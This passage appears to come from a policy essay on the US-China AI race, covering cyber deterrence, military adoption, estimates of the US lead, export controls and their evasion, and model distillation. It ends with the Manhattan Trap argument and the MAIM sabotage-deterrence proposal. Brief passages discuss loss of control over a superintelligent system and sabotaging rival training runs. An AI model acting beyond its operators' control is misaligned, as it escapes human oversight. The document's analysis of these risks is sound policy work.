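A web browser that updates itself might do better than the top row. Hospital scanners and power station control systems may be closer to the bottom row, where a six-month lead barely helps. The calculation leaves out some complications, such as that a published patch can show attackers where the vulnerability was. It also assumes that intruders are not already inside. Chinese hackers had already entered American infrastructure and communications networks in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and a new model has to find them before it can protect those systems.

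Denial will leave gaps, so the United States would need punishment to cover them. Smith thinks punishment is much less certain in an AI conflict than in nuclear war. He imagines China gaining a big lead in AI, breaking into American banks and brokerages and wiping out people's savings. Launching nuclear weapons in return would be absurd. Hacking China back might fail, because China's better AI would also defend its networks. A country with the weaker model would therefore lack the assured ability to retaliate that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

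Smith's point is a good reason for the United States not to fall behind, but it does less to explain how an American lead would restrain both sides. A leader that doesn't fear retaliation in kind has one less reason to hold back. The example also slightly overstates how helpless the victim would be, since banks keep backup records. Washington has said since 2011 that it may answer a serious cyberattack by any necessary means, including military ones, and China showed in 2025 how much trouble it could cause by restricting rare earth exports. The best evidence of punishment working between these two countries is the temporary fall in Chinese commercial spying after 2014, which resulted more from criminal charges and threatened sanctions than from superior hacking.

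Smith thinks the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, he expects cyberwarfare to matter less. A lead would then be safer to hold but less valuable, because a country with a slightly worse model could also protect itself.

### From the laboratory to the armed forces

Better models add to military strength only when armed forces can put them to use. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead at roughly three to seven months and calls it effectively meaningless for military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted there, says that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems.

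The arithmetic is simple:

lead in the field = lead in models + China's delay − America's delay

If the United States gets a model six months before China but takes 24 months to put it to use, while China takes 12, China fields the equivalent capability six months earlier. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, likewise told Fox Business that the contest is not a sprint to the latest model (*America's artificial intelligence advantage faces growing challenge from China's accelerated tech push*).

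American officials largely agree. The Action Plan says the bottleneck is often slow adoption in large organisations, more than a shortage of models. The Department of War declares in its memorandum that "speed wins" and wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the strategy as making the spread of AI through the forces the decisive factor.

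The Biden administration's 2023 strategy also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, though with less specific plans (Defense One, 2026). In June 2026 Trump issued another memorandum to speed up adoption by the military and intelligence agencies (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Three such orders in three years suggest that the earlier ones were not being followed.

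Some of the obstacles are technical. Many military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to the company's models only through the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot build them into weapons or equipment in the field. Estes adds that battlefield AI needs clean data, secure computers and clear authority to act, and that most programmes stall before a prototype becomes a system that troops trust.

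The US lead in models belongs first to the companies that build them, and they can refuse some government uses. Anthropic, whose models are among the country's best, refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but about a month later it told them there was no immediate need. The NSA kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model throughout.

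But cyber operations need no new ships or factories, and a small team of specialists can start using a model on the day it arrives. An expert interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare because software is AI's native environment. Adoption for everyday work can be quick as well. Stanley says that up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used AI across the department before it existed, though office tasks such as editing a supply report differ from using AI in combat. China's advantage in adoption is also uncertain. Beijing can direct companies to work with its army, but its forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and the January memorandum describes two decades of American combat data as an asset that no other military can copy.

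The reply successfully defends the link for hacking and some intelligence work, where a few months can matter a great deal, but it is much weaker for drones, ships and command systems. This is a problem for supporters of dominance, because a short lead matters most against cheap intrusions, which are the hardest acts to deter, and least in a war over Taiwan, where deterrence is more likely to work.

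## How large the American lead is and what holds it up

A lead of a few months is most useful in hacking and intelligence work, so it matters how many months the United States has. Published estimates range from two months to more than a year. Some of that spread reflects disagreement, but much of it arises because analysts compare different things.

### Compute, chip output and revenue

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one in October. RAND's Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, had put it at about ten to one in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated 16 to one, but according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, IFP compared only the top laboratories in each country and counted the compute that the Chinese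 rent abroad. 80,000 Hours uses the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, although IFP's comparison was narrower. All these ratios are estimates, because Chinese companies don't publish how many chips they have stockpiled, smuggled or rented.

The gap in production is much wider. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China each year. That figure presumably counts chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan as American. China's total compute is closer to the American level because much of it comes from American chips, which will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

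China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue helps pay for the next round of chips, though Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can also draw on their other businesses. Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited capital and chip controls both hold back Chinese laboratories, so they would probably trail somewhat even if Washington let them buy any chip.

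### The gap between models

Analysts can measure the American lead in models by asking how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the index (uncertainty range 149 to 157), while DeepSeek's V3.2, released the same month, scored 145 (141 to 147). 80,000 Hours gives a gap of six and a half months in late 2026.

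The American lead is similar in hacking skills. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the best American models. But McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it closer to six months behind on cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

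Estimates like these fluctuate because laboratories release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model in July that matches an American model from January. The gap is then six months. If no better Chinese model appears until December, the gap grows to 11 months and then shrinks when the new model is released. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American frontier. It matters more to Washington, but it is a forecast that depends on how many chips China will have.

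Release dates also understate the lead, because Chinese laboratories tend to release their models sooner after training. On Noahpinion, Smith counts four months from the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos to the release of the Chinese GLM-5.3, but seven from the end of Mythos's training. To account for this difference, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, for a total of nine. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also suggests a gap of up to nine months as the United States tightens its restrictions.

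Other writers think the lead has almost gone. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief in April 2026 put it at two to three months, but gave no method or source. The same month, a Stanford report concluded that China had "nearly erased" the lead in performance (Rogelberg 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*). The report cites scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one there by 2.7 per cent, down from 17 per cent in 2023 (Elbaum 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*). But this percentage doesn't show how many months China is behind. Two models can also satisfy ordinary users almost equally well when only one can hack into a bank, which is the ability that matters for deterrence.

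### Turning a compute ratio into months

A tenfold advantage in compute sounds as if it should give a longer lead than seven months. To see how long, suppose the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year. A country with R times as much compute as its rival is then where the rival will be after t years, when g^t = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

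The result depends heavily on g. If developers use five times as much compute each year, g is 5. If better methods also make each unit of compute three times as productive, and those methods spread to both countries, g is 15, because the follower needs less compute every year to reach a given result.

| Compute ratio | Lead if g is 5 | Lead if g is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months |
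| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 31 | 26 months | 15 months |

IFP converted its ratio of 16 into a lead of about 13 months, which implies a g of about 13. When progress is faster, the same compute advantage is worth fewer months, though the leader's models are just as far ahead in capability. If AI began to speed up AI research and g rose to 100, a tenfold lead in compute would be worth only six months, but AI would advance much more in those six months than it does in six months now.

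The observed gap is shorter than the formula predicts for any ratio of ten or more. One reason is that a country does not put all its chips into one model. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make as many copies or test as many others. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a Chinese laboratory that concentrates its chips can come closer on a single model than the national totals suggest. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed a fivefold American advantage and predicted a lead of three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

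Timing is probably another reason. The American advantage has been growing, and chips installed this autumn may not affect a company's models until next year, so today's gap partly reflects the smaller advantage of a year or two ago. The last reason is that Chinese laboratories learn from American models, which IFP thinks closes about half the gap.

### What the United States controls

Export controls help preserve the American lead by making compute scarcer and more expensive in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies paid around 60 per cent more for compute than they would have without the controls.

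| Item | Main controls | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The most advanced lithography machines since 2018 or 2019, more tools since 2022 | Its factories make decent chips but not the best ones |
| Advanced AI chips | Since October 2022, with tighter limits a year later | It cannot freely buy the leading American chips |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly | Since December 2024 | Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips |
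| Computing power rented abroad | Since November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Washington's December 2024 export controls aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. These aims went beyond keeping chips away from the Chinese army. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls and decides on licences.

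The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

A company that wants to export a controlled chip to China has to apply to BIS for a licence. BIS normally refuses under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" it may approve the sale and attach conditions. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a foreign owner may also need a licence to resell the chip or transfer it within the same country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

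NVIDIA's H200 shows how much the American lead depends on export policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export the chip to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. The H200 qualifies, but the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must show that the American market has enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. A 25 per cent tariff followed the next day, Mayer Brown (2026) reports.

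Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s, to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies still needed compute, so in 2026 they bought more than a million of the NVIDIA graphics cards that gamers and designers use, which fall just under the export limits.

### Where the controls leak

The biggest known leak came through TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips. TSMC produced about three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips, for Huawei, believing it was working for another Chinese company. Heim, who blames TSMC for lacking basic due diligence, estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. That is enough on paper for more than 30 of the clusters in the reference training run, though the chips were about four years behind the best American ones.

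Chip manufacturers know a chip's design and the customer's name, but neither reliably shows who will end up with the chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by reversing the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has approval or other evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

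Smuggling gets more attention. One network replaced the NVIDIA labels on AI chips with an invented brand's. It moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,000 at $30,000 each. Many such networks together make a difference. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If those ratios lasted, smuggling would shorten the American lead by about five months with g at 15, according to the table above.

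Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But BIS had only about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls, according to Astral Codex Ten, and NVIDIA lobbied for permission to sell more.

Some of the ways around the export controls were legal. The 2022 controls let NVIDIA keep selling slightly altered chips, and DeepSeek used them. Chinese companies stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory after news of the coming restrictions leaked in July 2024, five months early. A bridge connected a restricted chip factory to an unrestricted one so that the restricted factory could use the other's equipment.

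Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries were another gap. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, companies were unsure whether these subsidiaries still needed a licence. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that the subsidiaries needed a licence, and told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

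Renting has been the largest channel for Chinese access to restricted American chips. American rules stopped NVIDIA from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not clearly stop those companies from using the same chips in data centers owned by others. ByteDance runs a cluster of them in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model.

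### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this channel. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that "will provide direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

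A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 H100s, or one-fortieth of the 30,000-chip cluster in the reference training run. The limit also applies to the combined total of data centres linked to share work, so a developer should not be able to avoid it by spreading one run over many small sites.

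The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. Licences are also required for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of what BIS calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies that file reports are exempt from this second requirement.

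It may not stop all the renting, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product a customer sees next. ByteDance needs enormous amounts of compute for recommendations, and checking that it did not train models on the same chips would take the same kind of monitoring as a treaty. BIS instead relies on suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers.

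The rule could also fail in court. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", but the agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law to cover remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

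The Commerce Department's own announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with directing the rule. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Bessent had said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China, but Commerce had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Commerce, which will enforce the rule, may therefore be less keen on it than the Treasury and the National Security Council are.

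In the same document, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an export control on some model weights. The United States did this even as it tightened controls on the hardware used to make models.

### Learning from the leader

Chips only partly explain how China keeps up. Chinese laboratories also benefit from following American ones, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can use methods that American laboratories have already proved, without paying for the experiments that failed. They can wait a few months and buy the same training data far more cheaply. They can also hire people, read blog posts or steal secrets.

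Distillation is the form of copying that causes the most anger. A developer sends a strong model millions of questions, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This has become more valuable as frontier models have come to rely more on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task over and over and learns from what succeeds. A follower can copy the successful attempts and skip most of the rest. American companies devote more than half their computing resources to these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

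DeepSeek used its own models to show how well distillation works. A small model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. Distilling one's own model is ordinary engineering, but American companies object when others distil their models without permission.

IFP estimates that China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. In the formula, halving the months means taking the square root of the compute ratio, so a 16-fold disadvantage becomes fourfold, as if Chinese laboratories had four times as many chips. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the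 gap could almost double without distillation.

I would be wrong to read these figures as measurements.

IFP had little evidence to calibrate its estimate, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Distillation accounts for less of the difference if Chinese laboratories also catch up by concentrating their chips on a few models. ChinaTalk, however, suspects that all the forms of drafting together are worth more than 6.5 months. If distillation ended, the gap would also take time to widen, because Chinese models would retain the capabilities they had already gained. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly warns that Chinese developers lock in the gains from each new American model they distil.

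### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. In the most detailed early report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba had collected 151 million of them. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand and data taken from American laboratories to train Kimi K3.

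Most of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Anthropic also decided for itself which exchanges counted as distillation. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which gives the accusations some independent support. However, a model could also pick up those names from chatbot conversations posted online. The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong, but it is much less certain how much the copying improved any particular Chinese model.

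Ahmed reports that Chinese laboratories reject the charge. Their defenders can point to real inventions, particularly DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of fewer chips, which American laboratories have also used. Some Chinese researchers also doubt that relying on distillation is wise. Toner describes the conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service, which is a weaker accusation than theft.

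Anthropic and OpenAI now try to prevent distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though they may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. It also expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

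Programming ability will be especially hard to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer has to see what it does. A Chinese laboratory can record those actions, keep the ones that produced working code and train on them without seeing the hidden reasoning. Cyberattacks and automated AI research, where Washington most wants a lead, both depend on programming.

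### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

Supporters of controls say the policy could work much better without the leaks. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies closed the loopholes and stopped distillation, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is plausible, since it is close to what IFP expects from the present compute ratio alone. The upper one is doubtful, because a 24-month lead would take a compute ratio of 225 with g at 15, and 25 even with g at 5. Anthropic would also gain from this policy, because its models compete with Chinese ones.

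Critics answer that export controls create the Chinese competitors they are meant to prevent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that the controls failed to stop Chinese laboratories, cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and provoked Beijing into restricting rare earths. Meanwhile, Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Chinese companies that cannot buy from NVIDIA have to buy elsewhere, and their orders to Huawei pay for its next chip.

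This is probably true to some extent, but selling China more chips might not slow Huawei down. Astral Codex Ten argues that Beijing wants self-sufficiency in any case and would use American chips while it developed its own. The H200 episode supports this, since Washington offered a better chip than China could make in quantity and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it. Selling much more freely would also shrink the American lead immediately. IFP calculated that one proposal to export a more advanced chip would have reduced the American compute advantage from between ten and 30 times to about two times. With g at 15, a drop from ten times to two cuts the lead from ten months to three.

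China's other strengths do not make up for its shortage of chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, discusses three of them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but does not supply the chips it lacks. It educates many of the world's best AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. And its supposed advantage in data matters little because both countries' laboratories train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

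It is harder to predict how long the chokepoints will last. The common estimate of another five to ten years has no clear source. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, but attributes that part of its account mostly to personal conversations. This is an informed guess about China's plan and offers little evidence of whether the plan will succeed.

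America's chip output is 50 times China's. For China to catch up in ten years, its output relative to America's would have to multiply by about 1.5 every year (1.5^10 is about 58). To catch up in five, it would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year. Catching up in ten years seems possible given China's industrial record. Doing it in five would probably require a breakthrough in lithography or memory, or a collapse in Taiwanese production.

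However, China does not need to catch up with the United States to train a dangerous model. Heim estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more electricity and harder engineering. If the Chinese government made it a priority, it could put those chips in one place years before Chinese industry could supply everyone else. The chokepoints will therefore stop limiting the capability of China's best model well before they stop limiting how many copies China can run.

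## Whether seeking dominance makes war or accidents likelier

If the American chokepoints last another five to ten years, Chinese leaders will have that long to decide how to respond. They might become more careful, as supporters of dominance hope, or they might conclude that the United States means to put China permanently at its mercy and that waiting will only make things worse.

### The security dilemma

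In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make other states less safe. Those states respond with steps of their own, and everyone can end up in more danger even though nobody wanted a war. Sarah Kreps, writing with colleagues, retells his argument with uncertainty at its centre. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack tends to assume the worst.

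An AI model is often both defensive and threatening. For example, American officials can truthfully call Mythos, which the NSA uses, a defensive model, but Chinese officials would also be right to call it a threat.

Withholding chips seems gentler because it destroys nothing. Washington can say the controls keep computing power from an army that might use it against Americans, but they also affect Chinese car makers and universities, and one of their aims in 2024 was to hold back China's chip industry. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to keep China weak, so it pushes harder for self-sufficiency and limits its rare earth exports. Americans can then cite those responses as proof that they were right to worry.

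Chip denial could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. China has a reason to want the island's chip factories intact while it can buy their best AI chips, and each new restriction weakens that reason a little. The effect is probably small, because China still buys many other chips from Taiwan and would lose far more than chips in a war.

Talk of decisive advantage does more obvious harm. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim about the most advanced AI that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." It also quotes Amodei's call for democracies to seek "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Both men were writing mainly for American readers, but Chinese planners can read these statements too, and they have to consider that the statements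 may be sincere.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Katzke and Futerman published their paper a month later. They accept the assumptions of people who want such a race and try to show that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. Their subject is artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, which is much narrower than what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The argument runs as follows:

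1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, the advance must be sudden, or rivals could keep pace, and it must defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. Governments put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before it was finished.
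4. A sudden advance also leaves little time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat a great power's army would be catastrophic out of control.
5. If its makers did keep control, a few people would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies.
6. Both governments should therefore prefer joint restraint to a race.

The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal its work, but security strong enough to stop them would leave Beijing fewer options short of an attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack, none of which helps much. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race it. The United States might hide the project, though a project that large would be unlikely to stay secret. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close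 that nobody would have time to be careful.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players risk nothing in a war game, however, while a Chinese attack on American data centres could start the nuclear war that Beijing most wants to avoid. They think an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited. But China would also have to believe that superintelligence was close, that Washington would use it against China and that a strike would stop its development. Another reason to doubt that China would attack is that the United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

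Supporters of dominance accept different parts of the argument. Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence would be decisive and worries about the power it would give a few people, but he hopes the American constitutional system can cope. Dodge and Hochberg, like most officials, do not rely on the claim that superintelligence would be decisive. The lead they want would strengthen American forces and defences without ending nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman concede that this is the usual view in Washington and that it does not require a race to superintelligence. Their "trap" argument therefore applies to fewer people than its name suggests, but it does apply to anyone who says, as Trump did, that "whoever wins AI wins", because that person has to explain why Beijing would not act to avoid losing.

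Some officials accept the risk of accidents but think it is worth taking. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is imperfect when an AI's goals do not fully match those of the people using it.

Fearon's reasons for doubting a disarming first strike undermine the first step of the argument. He also writes in Kreps and colleagues that even perfect missile defence would not end the nuclear threat, because a country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, and that even a brilliant drone swarm design would need factories to build it. If he is right, states have much less reason to race for superintelligence or to attack a rival that is building it. But this would restrain leaders only if they believed him, and Miles Brundage, a researcher who contributed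 to the same volume, warns that a state might strike first on incomplete information.

### How beliefs about accidents change the choice

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if the other raced. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma described in the earlier discussion of treaties, in which racing is always the better choice.

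The fear of an accident can turn one into the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to a government, joint restraint 50 and losing 0. The chance of a catastrophe that hits both countries is 20 per cent if both race and 15 per cent if only one does. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

If catastrophe is worth −100, racing alone is worth 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (−100) = 70. If both race, each gets 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20. The table gives all the results.

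| What the two governments do | Value if catastrophe is −100 | Value if catastrophe is −500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| This one races alone | 70 | 10 |
| Both race | 20 | −60 |
| This one holds back alone | −15 | −75 |

If catastrophe is valued at −100, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 70 rather than 50 if the rival holds back, and 20 rather than −15 if the rival races. At −500, a government should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same (50 rather than 10), but race if it expects its rival to race (−60 rather than −75). Holding back becomes the better response to restraint once catastrophe is valued below about −233. Below −800, holding back is best whatever the rival does, because a second racer adds more danger than its chance of winning is worth.

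The probability of catastrophe matters as much as the damage. If catastrophe still counts as −500 but a government thinks a lone race carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, racing alone is worth 70 again and the temptation to cheat returns. The break-even point is about 8 per cent. Nobody can measure the risk that closely, so American and Chinese advisers could agree on everything else and still give their leaders opposite advice.

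Katzke and Futerman argue that in a trust dilemma inspection can be far from perfect. If catastrophe is valued at −500, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 27 per cent chance that its rival will too. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the order that produces a trust dilemma, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. But both figures depend on the assumption that losing the race is not much worse than taking part in it. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, at −500, a government would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

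According to Arbel and Tokson, Vice President JD Vance has said that Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused. Leaders who believe this will demand much better proof before they agree to stop. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The article presents racing there as unavoidable, but in the example racing is only one of two stable outcomes. A leader who fears losing as much as extinction would still find the safer outcome hard to reach.

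### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that fears superintelligence has options short of war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed to base a system of deterrence on them. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state threatens to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence, so that nobody expects such a bid to succeed. The threats would rise in steps:

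- Spies watch the rival's laboratories and data centres.
- Saboteurs secretly spoil a training run, for example by corrupting the model.
- Hackers openly attack the computers.
- As a last resort, missiles destroy the data centres.

This is mostly deterrence by denial. The attacker stops the project before it is finished, rather than retaliating after an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to explain their threats in advance, keep their projects visible to each other and avoid protecting them so heavily that they seem to be preparing for a fight. They hope this arrangement would last for some years, until something easier to verify could replace it.

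MAIM would not preserve American dominance, because it works only if the leading country's projects remain vulnerable. A better American model that fixed every security hole in American networks would weaken MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this could be dangerous, since better surveillance and security may defeat covert sabotage. If so, the whole system would rest on the threat of missiles.

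Critics also doubt that anyone would know when to act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines among the differences from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. They add that a threat can work without a precise line, since nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response. The grid is a doubtful example, because Chinese hackers have already broken into American infrastructure without shutting it down. AI also already does much of the programming at leading laboratories, so an outsider would struggle to tell when human decisions stopped mattering.

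Hidden projects raise a similar problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the deterrence proposal understates this difficulty. A developer could spread its work over many sites, so that destroying one would only slow it down. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that earlier red lines could leave more time. They are probably right that the largest sites are hard to hide, but their answer is weaker for improvements that developers make with chips they already have.

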